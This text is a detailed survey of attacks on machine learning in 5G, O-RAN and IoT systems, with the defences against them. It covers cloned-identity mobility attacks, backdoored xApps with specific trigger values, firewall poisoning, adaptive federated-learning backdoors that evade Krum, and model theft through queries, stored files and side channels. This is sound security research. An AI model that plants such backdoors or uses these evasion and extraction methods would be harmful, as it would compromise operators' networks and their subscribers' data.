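The NWDAF in the 5G core can predict where a phone will go next, so that the network can prepare capacity there in advance. *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of attacks on such predictions. Privacy law makes real records of subscribers' movements hard to obtain, so the researchers used an Ericsson simulator with the layout of a real Airtel network in India.

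They simulated 10,000 subscribers for each of three movement patterns, trained the models on four days and tested them on a fifth. A prediction counted as correct only if it gave both the right base station and roughly the right length of stay. Without an attack, the models were right 75.2% of the time for commuters, 44.8% for people who moved like taxi drivers and 37.6% for those who moved like street vendors.

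The attacker uses pairs of devices that share a cloned subscriber identity. The two devices in each pair stay near different base stations, perhaps across the city from each other, and take turns connecting. The network records a single subscriber jumping back and forth, sometimes faster than anyone could travel. With 100 of these devices (50 pairs), accuracy for the commuter group fell from 75% to 40%.

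The hostile devices were about 1% of the total but produced a much larger share of the records. In the data the researchers used to test their defence, 200 hostile devices generated 142,560 records, while 10,000 commuters generated 110,811. Pairs produced more records than larger groups because only one device in each pair is idle at any time. Over ten time steps, ten devices produce 50 records as pairs but only 10 as a single group.

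However, predictions for the real commuters did not get worse. The average fell because it now included many unpredictable hostile records. Al Atiiq and colleagues class this as an attack on a model already in use. Poisoning would begin only if the operator took the lower average as a sign that people's habits had changed and retrained the model on the new records. The study did not measure how much damage retraining would do. An operator who tracked accuracy separately for long-standing subscribers would see no reason to retrain.

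As a defence, the researchers used k-means clustering, which divides records into a chosen number of groups so that each record is close to the centre of its group. With two groups, it separated the hostile devices from the legitimate ones, mainly because a hostile device stayed at every base station for the same length of time. The operator can then exclude the hostile group from the next training run.

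An attacker could vary the lengths of stay, though longer stays produce fewer records, and the paper does not resolve this case. K-means also always returns the number of groups it is set to find. On a day without an attack, it would still split the legitimate subscribers in two, and someone would have to recognise that neither group was hostile. A simple limit on travel speed would catch the impossible journeys but not jumps between neighbouring cells.

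### A backdoor in an xApp

An attacker who controls the training can go further. *How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues, 2025) considers a supplier who trains an xApp with a backdoor and sells it through a marketplace. The xApp divides a base station's 50 blocks of radio capacity among three services, including mobile broadband. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each action and learns to prefer the actions with the highest rewards.

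To plant the backdoor, the attacker changes two KPMs in a small share of the training records, setting the number of connected users to 19 and the power headroom (how much more power a phone could transmit with) to 15. The attacker also alters the reward so that the model learns to give broadband only three blocks whenever these two values appear together.

The attack's success depended heavily on the share of records poisoned. The trigger worked 3% of the time when 0.5% of records were poisoned, 90% of the time at 1%, and 92% at 10%. At 25%, the success rate fell to 1%. The researchers are not sure why, but suggest that so much poisoned data may stop the model from learning a useful policy. It then chooses the attacker's action whether or not the trigger is present, and no operator would deploy it. This attack adjusts the reward after each training episode. An older one that changes the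 reward by a fixed amount succeeded less than 1% of the time at every share. A supplier can test different settings before selling the xApp, but an outsider who can only contribute data cannot.

The researchers then ran a poisoned xApp on Colosseum, an emulator that connects real radios through simulated channels. The xApp gave a broadband user about 30 blocks until the trigger arrived. After that, it mostly gave the user three, and the user's throughput fell by 87% on average.

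The attacker still has to deliver the trigger, either by altering the base station's reports or by writing to the controller's database. Phones influence both KPMs, so a group of ordinary phones might produce the trigger without a break-in, though the study did not test this.

Lacava and colleagues tested no defence, but their data suggest that an operator could protect itself by comparing incoming KPMs with the values its own network normally produces and holding back any that are new. In the original records, the number of users was never 19 and the power headroom was always 0 or 31. A second trigger, made of impossible negative values, worked equally well in the offline tests, but a basic range check would have stopped it.

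### A handful of requests that open a firewall

A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website or cloud service. Most look for known attacks. Some instead learn what legitimate users type into each field and block everything else. This can stop new attacks, but it also lets anyone who submits a request influence the rules.

*WAPP* (2026) measures how much influence that is. The researchers trained a firewall on 990 harmless requests to the username field of a practice application, then tried ten attacks on it. They assumed that the poisoned requests had already passed the existing firewall:

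| Poisoned share of training requests | Approximate number | Attacks admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 100% |

A small amount of poisoned data is enough because the firewall allows any character that appeared in a field even once in its training data. After the poisoning, it still accepted all the harmless test requests, so users would have had no reason to complain.

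The proposed defence checks several signs of trustworthy traffic, such as whether requests came from at least 50 addresses over at least 12 hours. An attacker with 60 addresses can meet both conditions by spreading requests over 12 hours or more. The most effective part was a rule that allows a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of the values in a field. In a test where the attacker had met the other conditions, the chosen character never appeared in more than half of the values, so every attempt failed.

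With its default settings, the defence blocked every attack on the username field even when 10% of the training requests were poisoned. But it also blocked 12 of 15 harmless usernames and every harmless comment in a free-text comment field. A rule against rare characters blocks the apostrophes used in database attacks, but it also blocks names such as O'Brien. On a separate set of more structured requests, the filter blocked only 2% of harmless ones with all seven of its checks switched on. The defence therefore suits fields such as item numbers much better than fields where people write freely. The comment field was a poor candidate from the start, since the undefended firewall let through 30% of attacks there even without poisoning.

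All these tests used practice applications and generated traffic, so they do not show how often the firewall would block real customers of a cloud service.

### Detectors that learn from every record

Some detectors update themselves after each new record instead of retraining at intervals, which leaves no natural point to inspect the data. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested five such detectors on an IoT dataset. In one attack, they mislabeled a share of the training records. The table shows accuracy with and without adversarial training, which here meant adding attacked copies of the records to the training data.

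| Detector | No poison | 40% of labels wrong | No poison, adversarial training | 40% wrong, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Adaptive random forest | 94.2% | 83.9% | 12.3% | 7.6% |
| Streaming random patches | 93.6% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 15.3% |
| Leveraging bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% | 42.9% | 29.6% |

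The two Hoeffding trees had probably learned nothing that the attack could damage, which would explain why they appear to resist it completely. A detector that gave every record the more common label would match their accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score, the study's four measures. The attack did damage the two detectors at the bottom of the table.

Adversarial training made most of the detectors far worse, even without an attacker. When an attack changes labels, the attacked copies that adversarial training adds are just more records with wrong labels. The one success the study highlights came when every label was wrong, and adversarial training brought the streaming random patches detector back to 90.6%. But the data have only two labels, so changing a wrong label makes it right, and the defence may have just undone the attack. It would be useless to an operator who didn't already know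 that every label was wrong.

A second attack added random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range without changing the labels. With noise in 40% of the records, the accuracy of leveraging bagging fell from 89.4% to 60.7%, and adversarial training raised it to 90.4%. With noise in every record, the undefended detector's accuracy was 94.2%, higher than without noise. Nwokoye and colleagues have not repeated the runs, so small differences between these figures mean little.

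The researchers also tried drift detectors, which raise an alarm when a model's pattern of errors changes. During the noise attack on leveraging bagging, the most sensitive detector raised 24 alarms, and one coincided with a poisoned record. No alarm coincided with a poisoned record during the label attacks. An operator can learn from such an alarm that something has changed, but not which records to delete.

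How much poisoned data an attacker needs depends on how the model learns. The firewall changed its rule after one example, while the xApp needed enough altered records to associate a rare pair of values with a reward. A detector that weighs many examples against each other can tolerate more errors. An attacker who controlled 40% of its labels would already have deep access to the operator's systems.

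### Federated averaging and its alternatives

In federated learning, the server never receives the training data, so it cannot filter individual records. In each round, it sends the current model to some or all of the participants, known as clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is a list of the resulting changes to the model's parameters.

The standard way to combine the updates, federated averaging, adds their mean to the current model:

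new model = old model + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

where uᵢ is the update from client i and n is the number of clients in the round. In practice, the server often gives more weight to clients with more data.

If four honest clients send 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 for a single parameter, the mean is 1.0. If a fifth, hostile client sends 10, the mean rises to 2.8, twice the largest value from an honest client. The attacker could move the mean as far as they liked by sending a larger number.

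*Robust aggregation* replaces the mean with a rule that limits the effect of unusual updates:

- The *median* takes the middle value for each parameter. In the example, it moves only from 1.0 to 1.1, and it would not move further if the attacker sent a million.
- The *trimmed mean* discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Without 0.6 and 10, the mean of the other three is 1.13.
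- *Krum* compares whole updates and selects one. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of hostile clients it is meant to tolerate, and picks the update with the lowest total. With five clients and f = 1, it counts two neighbours. The values 0.9 and 1.1 tie at 0.13, while the hostile value scores 153.

Krum requires 2f + 2 to be less than n, so with 20 clients it can tolerate at most eight hostile ones. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest totals.

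### The room that honest differences leave

These rules work well against an attacker who sends 10. A more careful attacker might send 1.25, which lies between two honest values:

| Rule | Honest clients only | Hostile client sends 10 | Hostile client sends 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.05 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| Krum | 0.9 or 1.1 | 0.9 or 1.1 | 1.25 |

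Krum now selects the hostile update and discards all the honest ones, because the hostile update's two nearest neighbours are only 0.15 away, one on either side. The resulting error is small for one parameter in one round, but a model may have millions of parameters, and the attacker can try again in every round.

An attacker has more influence when the honest clients' updates vary more. If the honest clients had sent −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the mean and median would still be 1.0, but a hostile 10 would move the median to 1.5 instead of 1.1. Clients on a real network differ a great deal, since a gateway in a hospital handles different traffic from one in a steelworks. A server could set a stricter limit on unusual updates, but the most unusual one might come from the only gateway that has encountered a new kind of attack.

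Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, state the problem more generally by measuring an attack by δ, the distance between the average honest update and the average hostile one. A rule that lets the model learn anything has to accept some updates, so an attack with a small enough δ can get past any such rule. Their attacks based on this principle broke all 13 existing defences they tested, using one to four hostile clients out of 20.

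### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

The difficulty for an attacker is to find out how large a deviation the server will accept. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, solve it by learning from the shared model, which the server sends back to every client. After each round, the attacker tests the new model for signs of the backdoor. To recognise these signs, the attacker trains six small models, some with the backdoor and some without, and then a classifier that tells the two kinds apart. The classifier's average score v over the last few rounds, between 0 and 1, sets the balance of the next update:

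loss = backdoor loss + (1 − v) × distance from the current shared model

If the backdoor seems to be getting into the shared model, v is high and the attacker concentrates on strengthening it. If the server seems to be rejecting the backdoor, v is low and the attacker stays closer to the shared model.

The test used ten clients, one of them hostile, and two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). The trigger was a small white square in the corner of the image. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

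| Server's rule | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary attack | Fashion-MNIST, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.2% | not tested | 50.6% | not tested |
| Krum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 99.2% | 1.4% | 83.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 28.4% | 26.2% | 23.1% | 37.4% |
| Median | 24.3% | 20.4% | 18.4% | 29.4% |

Krum was one of the best defences against the ordinary attack but the worst against the adaptive one because, as the example with 1.25 shows, once it selects the hostile update, it uses nothing else. The median and trimmed mean let some of the ordinary attack through, but their performance changed much less under the adaptive one. They mix values from different clients, so it is harder for the attacker to tell how much of the update got through.

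These figures are close to the attacker's best case. McGaughey and colleagues tried three distance measures and reported the most successful one for each rule, but a real attacker could not know in advance which one that would be. With the wrong measure, the attack on Krum with CIFAR-10 succeeded only 2.5% of the time. On Fashion-MNIST, the successful attack on Krum also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 88.2% to 81.7%, which an operator might notice.

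Attackers who want to degrade the shared model's overall performance may not need to communicate with each other. In the *XFED* attack (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), each hostile client computes an honest update and then pushes it in the opposite direction. The client bases the size of the push on how much the shared model has changed from round to round, which roughly indicates how much honest updates differ. It needs no other information about the server or the other clients.

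With 20% of clients hostile, the attack caused these losses:

| Server's rule | Points of accuracy lost, MNIST | Points of accuracy lost, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 81 | 77 |
| Median | 12 | 26 |
| Trimmed mean | 15 | 51 |
| Multi-Krum | 13 | 22 |
| FLAME | 79 | 68 |
| FLTrust | 7 | 9 |

FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates, discards the outliers and limits the size of the rest, did little better than plain averaging here. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, FLAME and several other elaborate defences had already failed with 5% of clients hostile.

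FLTrust did best because the server trains on a small trusted dataset of its own and compares the direction of each client's update with that of its own update. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust when such a dataset is available. Otherwise, they recommend Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are hostile. But Multi-Krum failed against the adaptive backdoor with only 10% of clients hostile, so the advice to use it applies to attacks that degrade the model's general performance, not to backdoors.

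### Defences that held

A server with a small clean dataset can also repair a model after aggregation. Fenaux and colleagues point out that robust aggregation stops updates with a large δ, while further training on clean data removes backdoors that entered with a small one. An attacker must therefore find a δ small enough to pass the first defence but large enough to survive the second. The researchers tested combinations of the two defences against an attacker who knew the server's rule and saw every honest update before sending their own. Three combinations withstood the attack in every setting they tried.

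The server needed clean data equal to about 1 to 4% of the total training data. Mouri and colleagues object that keeping such data on a server goes against the purpose of federated learning. This objection is stronger for a phone keyboard, where the data are private messages, than for an IDS, where an operator can record traffic from its own test devices. The recordings would have to be varied, though, because FLTrust's accuracy on shopping data fell from 74% to 62% when Mouri and colleagues made the trusted dataset less representative.

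An attack can also do more harm to the attacker's own model than to the shared one. In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) trained an IDS with three clients, one of which mislabelled up to 60% of its training records. The accuracy of the hostile client's model fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, while the shared IDS stayed within 0.02 percentage points of its original 99.96%. A server that tested each client's model separately would have detected the hostile one.

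The shared IDS withstood the attack because it combined the clients' models by voting instead of averaging. Each of the three clients contributed 100 decision trees, all 300 voted on each record, and the 200 from honest clients outvoted the rest. The researchers expect averaging to do worse and plan to test it. The result comes from a single run. With two possible labels, a model trained on data with 60% of the labels wrong should be wrong most of the time, which does not match one of the reported figures, so the attack may have been milder than described. It was also cruder than a backdoor, which could leave a client's model accurate on normal traffic and so let it pass the server's test.

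Other encouraging results come from tests against simpler attackers. *SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) tracks how each client's updates change over time and rejects those that do not fit the pattern. It reached up to 99.01% accuracy on IoT traffic, in experiments that included cases with half the clients hostile. But its threat model excludes hostile clients that cooperate and attackers that adapt to the defence, the cases that broke most of the rules above. The defence does address a practical conflict, which is that encrypting updates stops the server from reading private data out of them but makes them harder to check for poison.

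### How many devices an attacker could control

Many of these experiments assume that 10 or 20% of clients are hostile. Mouri and colleagues note that 20% of a system with a million devices would be 200,000 devices. Controlling that many usually requires a command server, which a firewall could detect and block. Their own attack doesn't need one because malware can carry it out on each device without further instructions, but the malware still has to reach the devices.

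If a quarter of the cameras in a system run the same vulnerable firmware, one piece of malware could in principle infect all of those cameras. Attackers can also register fake clients, which cost little to run as virtual machines. A server that checks identities can keep many of them out, and on a mobile network each fake client might need its own subscription.

An attacker can gain control of a large share of the clients much more easily in a small system. If ten factories train a shared IDS, one compromised factory is 10% of the clients, as in the experiment by McGaughey and colleagues. A factory is usually better protected than a home camera, but the attacker needs to compromise only one to reach that share.

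Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, ran 875 experiments to find out why backdoors planted by several clients together work so well. They found that the number of attackers mattered more than giving each one a different piece of the trigger, which earlier studies had credited. Adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the set-up, while splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. In one setting, a single attacker who injected the backdoor four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers, so limiting the number of clients is not enough if each can contribute repeatedly.

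An attacker can also have more influence than its share of devices suggests. In the mobility study, 1% of the devices produced a large part of the records. In federated averaging, if the server weights clients by the amount of data they claim to have, a client can gain influence by exaggerating. If the hostile client in the earlier example claimed 60% of all the data, the weighted mean would be 6.4 instead of 2.8. An operator can prevent this by capping each client's weight, and can likewise cap the number of records each subscriber adds to a training set.

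When the server picks only a few clients per round, it can also pick too many hostile ones by chance. If 10% of a large population is hostile and each round uses ten clients picked at random, about 7% of rounds will include three or more hostile clients, which is too many for a rule set to tolerate two. Larger rounds make this less likely but require more devices to train and send updates, which drains battery-powered sensors faster.

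## Stealing models and recovering the data they were trained on

A supplier may need months of measurements from live networks to train an xApp, and a competitor who copies the finished model avoids most of that work. An attacker with a copy can also practise evading the model offline, and the copy may reveal whose movements an operator recorded or what traffic a factory's machines produce. *Quantum-Based Solutions for Security Enhancement in Open Radio Access Networks* (Ngo, Raveendranathan and colleagues, 2026) lists the theft of xApp and rApp models and the leakage of training data among the threats to O-RAN. Researchers have measured these attacks mainly on cloud services, phone apps and small circuit boards.

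### Solving for a model with 21 queries

A cloud service that sells predictions has to answer its customers, and every answer carries some information about the model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little an attacker needs to copy a logistic regression, a simple classifier that many services offered. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a bias β and turns the total into a probability:

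p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

which is the same as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The attacker chose x and received p, so each answer gives a linear equation in the weights and the bias. A model with 20 features has 21 unknowns, so 21 queries are enough if none of the equations follows from the others. The attacker could send one query with every feature at 0, then 20 more that each set a single feature to 1. If the first query returns 0.40, the bias is ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.405. If setting the first feature to 1 then returns 0.60, its weight plus the bias is 0.405, so the weight is 0.81. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

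Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then copied them by querying the public interface. Copying an Amazon model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy made the same prediction as the original on every input tested.

A neural network's equations are not linear, so they can't be solved directly in this way. The attacker has to train a copy on the model's answers instead. In a local test on a small network with 2,225 parameters, a copy made with 1,112 queries agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, notes that the equation-solving method requires the attacker to know the model's architecture.

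### Labels instead of probabilities

Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places protects the model very little. In the example, an attacker could still tell that the first weight lies between 0.77 and 0.85, and could narrow the range with more queries.

Returning only a label protects the model better, because a label shows only which side of the decision boundary an input lies on. The attacker can take two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halve the gap between them by testing the midpoint. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the two inputs. With 20 features, 20 such points fix the boundary of a linear model, so the attack takes about 200 queries instead of 21. The attacker then knows the weights only relative to each other, but that is enough for evasion. For neural networks and for regressions with several classes, Tramèr and colleagues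 needed up to 100 times as many queries without probabilities.

A deep network's decision boundary is curved and cannot be determined from a small set of points, so attackers usually settle for an approximate copy. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) copied image classifiers small enough to run on microcontrollers, the cheap single-chip computers inside many IoT devices. Their attacker has brief physical access to the device, feeds images in through the camera's connection, and reads the label from an output pin. After 50,000 queries, the copies agreed with the originals on 79% to 84% of test images. From measured response times, they estimated that the queries would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the board and the model.

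An imperfect copy still helped attackers evade the original model. Images altered to mislead the copy, with each pixel changed by at most 8 steps out of 255, cut the accuracy of the original ten-class model from 85.3% to 38.0%. The accuracy of a model that detects whether a person is present fell only from 86.1% to 73.4%. Attacks that find each altered image by querying the original model directly can lower the ten-class model's accuracy further, but they need thousands of queries per image.

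The attacker in this experiment queried the models with images from the models' own training sets, which is close to the best case for an attacker. Someone copying an IDS would need realistic traffic from the victim's network. A malicious xApp can get realistic data by reading another xApp's real inputs and decisions in the shared database.

Some attacks recover a network's exact weights from queries alone by finding the inputs at which individual neurons switch on. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the known fast versions of these attacks work only on fairly small, simple networks that calculate with high precision, typically 64 bits. Models on devices often use 16 or 8 bits.

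### Reading the stored file

Attackers who own the device may be able to copy the model without querying it. SafetyCore is an Android service that detects nudity in pictures so that Google Messages can blur them. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) searched its files for "TFL3", the marker that identifies a common model format, and found the model unencrypted. The file held both the architecture and the weights.

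The weights were stored as 8-bit integers, which do not allow the gradient calculations that evasion attacks use. But the file also has to contain the scale s and the zero point z that give the integers their meaning:

weight ≈ s × (stored integer − z)

A free tool carried out this conversion, and the researchers used the result to alter images so that they bypassed the detector.

Encrypting the file would have stopped the search but might not have prevented the theft. The phone has to decrypt the model before running it, and someone with full control of the phone can intercept it as it loads. Most of the software that runs such models is open source, so the loading function is easy to find. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models, and 66% of the protected models could still be extracted. If those figures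 describe the same set of apps, about 80% of the models could be stolen. The figures cover only phone apps. A microcontroller that blocks its memory from being read out would resist this method better.

### Architecture from electromagnetic emissions

An attacker who cannot access the model file can measure the chip while it runs the model. Switching transistors draw current and give off a weak electromagnetic signal, and both depend on the calculation in progress. This kind of leak is called a *side channel*.

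In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) used this signal to recover the architecture of models on Google's Edge TPU, a chip that speeds up neural networks in small devices. They removed the board's fan and heat sink, used a motorised table to find the best spot for a probe, and recorded the signal with an oscilloscope. For the first layer, they ran about 5,500 possible configurations on the chip and picked the one whose signal best matched the target's. They then kept that configuration fixed and moved on to the next layer. Testing two layers together would have required about 30 million combinations.

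Across 18 real models, the method recovered an average of 99.91% of the settings, such as layer types and sizes, but none of the weights. It takes about three hours per layer, or three and a half days for a 28-layer model and a month for the largest one tested, which has 242 layers.

The task was easier because the researchers could load their own models onto the target board, which a locked product might not allow. The experiments also simplified it by assuming that the attacker would correctly guess any connections that skip layers.

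### Weights from power and emissions

To recover a weight, the attacker measures the chip's power use while the model processes known inputs. For each guess at the weight, the attacker multiplies it by each input to predict how many bits in the chip change or are set to 1, which affects power use. Over many inputs, the predictions from the right guess follow the measurements most closely.

*Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec et al., 2026) used a variant in which the attacker first learns how the chip behaves from a device whose weights they have set. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski et al., 2023) attacked NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which run larger models in cameras and robots. Both studies assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture.

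| Study | Target and equipment | Effort | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fillo and colleagues | Cortex-M4 microcontroller, ChipWhisperer-Lite measurement board | 50,000 measurements to learn the chip, then 171 for 99% success or 263 for 100% | One, exact to all 32 bits |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Nano, electromagnetic probe | 10 days of recording, 1–2 days of alignment, then 6 minutes per weight | 16-bit weights from the attacked layers |
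| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano, electromagnetic probe | 1 day of recording, 1 day of alignment, then 5 minutes per weight | 8-bit weights from the attacked layers |

The microcontroller's network had only 67 weights, and the attack recovered the first, which the chip multiplies by a number the attacker chooses. In later layers, that number depends on weights the attacker must already have recovered. The researchers also used the same board for learning and for the attack. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports that the ten days on the Jetson Nano produced around 15 million recordings. At five minutes per weight, recovering a model with a million weights would take nine and a half years of computing, although an attacker could divide the work among many machines.

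Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements to test whether these methods could recover a whole model. The attacker needed 5,000 measurements to make a copy as accurate as the original for an eight-layer network, and 20,000 for an 11-layer one. For ResNet-18, a common image model, even 200,000 were not enough. The same kind of attack recovers an AES encryption key from fewer than ten measurements. With realistic noise, recovering a network's first layer alone took more than ten million.

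Rounding can hide small weights from an attacker. In 16-bit arithmetic, the numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.003 to a running total of 8 leaves it at 8. Many small weights would produce the same total, so measuring it cannot distinguish them. Values also vary less in deeper layers, which gives the attacker less to compare. Qaiss and colleagues knew of no attack that had recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device. *Kraken* (2026) points out that an attacker may not need every layer. It also analyses a language model's emissions in the far field, beyond the chip's immediate surroundings.

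For now, stealing the stored model file is much more practical than recovering the weights from physical emissions. Emissions could still reveal the model's architecture to an attacker, which makes it easier to build a good copy from queries.

### Finding out what was in the training data

*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A model's predictions are often more confident for records it was trained on than for new ones. The attacker trains similar models on their own data to learn how predictions differ between the two.

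Hiding a model's output does not always stop an attacker from learning whether a record was in its training data. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, inferred this from the power use of two kinds of microcontroller, without seeing even a label. Their best score was 0.907, where guessing would score 0.5. At that score, the attack would correctly rank a record from the training data against one from outside it about 91% of the time. In 11 of 16 set-ups, the attack beat one that sees only labels.

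The attacker needs the device, a second one like it, the model's architecture and data similar to the original training data. The attack works best on models that are already vulnerable to ordinary membership inference. All the tests used images, so they do not show how well the method would identify a subscriber's records in a mobility model's training data. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used an Edge TPU's emissions to reconstruct the images it was processing. This would expose what a camera currently sees, but not the data its model was trained on.

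*Model inversion* works backwards from a class to an input that the model assigns to it with high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a model that recognised 40 people's faces. An earlier attack needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one face, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. They instead copied the model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed all the faces from the copy, which cut the number of queries by a factor of 20.

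The faces were recognisable because each class was one person. Inverting an IDS would at most give a typical flood or harmless flow, which reveals much less about any individual. A model that identifies individual devices by their traffic would be closer to the face example.

### What a federated update gives away

In federated learning, training records stay on the device, but the updates it sends to the server can reveal them. Suppose a single-layer detector outputs a probability p for one training record with features x and correct label y. The gradient is (p − y) × xᵢ for each weight and p − y for the bias. If the features are (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), the label is 0 and the model outputs 0.7, the weight gradients are 0.42, 0.14 and 0.35, and the bias gradient is 0.7. The server can recover the features by dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient. The first layer of a neural network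 can leak a single record in the same way.

When an update covers 100 records, the division gives only a weighted average of them, and several rounds of local training blur it further. A sensor that trains on one reading at a time is therefore much more exposed than a gateway that trains on a day's traffic. Even so, an average could show when a factory is idle, and an attacker can search for a set of records that would have produced the update. Dang and colleagues point out that a central server concentrates this risk because every update passes through it.

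### How much the defences against theft achieve

Query limits cannot stop an attack that needs only 21 queries. A limit of 1,000 a day would stretch a 50,000-query attack to 50 days, but an attacker with 50 accounts could finish in one day. Limits make more sense on a device that doesn't need to run its model often. Huckelberry and colleagues' fastest board was limited only by its camera, which delivered 30 images a second, so 50,000 queries took about half an hour. Limiting a parking sensor to one image a minute would stretch the same attack to about five weeks without affecting the sensor's normal work.

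If a model returns only labels, without confidence scores, an attacker can need up to 100 times as many queries to copy it. Copying is still possible, though, and in one case 50,000 labels were enough to produce a working copy. Honest customers also lose the scores, so an analyst could no longer sort an intrusion detection system's alerts by confidence.

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of the processor that even the device's operating system cannot read. Running the model there should block the interception that defeats ordinary encryption. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers, warns that many studies have found ways around such isolation. Isolation also does not in itself reduce the chip's emissions.

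Masking addresses the emissions by splitting each value into random parts, so that power use no longer depends on the value. According to an earlier survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues discuss, masking is too demanding for microcontrollers, but secure boot and locks on reading memory are practical. Kurian and colleagues suggest adding dummy operations or changing the order of layers on every run, but did not measure how well this works or how much it slows the chip. NVIDIA responded to the Jetson attack by advising users to prevent physical access, which is difficult for devices in public places, such as a camera on a lamp post.

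A *watermark* helps only after a theft. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, and a suspect model that gives the same answers is probably a copy. *THEMIS* (2025) proposes a way to add watermarks to models already installed on devices. A watermark could support a legal claim against a competitor, but it would not hinder an attacker who uses the copy privately to prepare evasion attacks. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about half the defences in their review dealt with theft and none dealt with adversarial inputs, although about a third of the attack papers did.

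### Hiding updates from the server

*Secure aggregation* lets a server add up updates without seeing any of them. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts:

| Client | Update | Masks | Value the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +7 − 3 | 4.6 |
| B | 0.9 | −7 + 4 | −2.1 |
| C | 1.5 | +3 − 4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

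The masks cancel, so the server gets the exact mean of 1.0. Masking adds communication and computation, however. In this simple form, 1,000 clients would need almost 500,000 shared masks, and if one client drops out, as battery-powered sensors with poor reception often do, the others have to help remove its masks. The total also stays visible, so if A and B worked together, they could subtract their own updates from it and learn C's.

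*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn from the result, including the finished model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, and M the training process, which includes some randomness. In its strictest form, the guarantee is that for any set of outcomes S

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^λ × Pr[M(D′) in S]

The parameter λ sets the strength of the protection. (Most papers write it as ε, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget.) Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a record is in the training data. If λ = 0.1, no result can raise that above 52.5%, but if λ = 5, it could rise to 99.3%. The label "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of λ.

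In federated learning, clients can achieve differential privacy by limiting the size of their updates and adding random noise. Averaging the updates cancels some of the noise. If each client's noise has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of about 0.32 for ten updates and 0.01 for 10,000. A shared IDS for ten factories would therefore lose much more accuracy than a model trained on thousands of phones. Dang and colleagues likewise warn that differential privacy can make a model less useful when clients have little data.

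### Private updates are harder to inspect for poison

Suppose client C is hostile and sends 10 instead of 1.5. After C adds its masks, the server receives 9.0 from C, and 4.6 and −2.1 from the other two clients. The mean rises from 1.0 to 3.8, but the three masked values don't reveal which client caused the increase. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need the individual updates that secure aggregation hides.

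The server could add up clients' updates in groups and compare the totals. With 100 clients in ten groups, each total would hide the individual updates of ten clients. But one hostile client can corrupt its group's total, and five in different groups can corrupt half the totals. The median of the totals would tolerate only four hostile clients in the worst case, compared with 49 if the server could see every update.

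Differential privacy limits the size of each client's update, which also limits how far that client can move the model. But if the server cannot see the updates, it has to rely on clients to apply the limit or require cryptographic proof that they did. Differential privacy also adds noise, which spreads honest updates further apart and makes malicious ones harder to detect.

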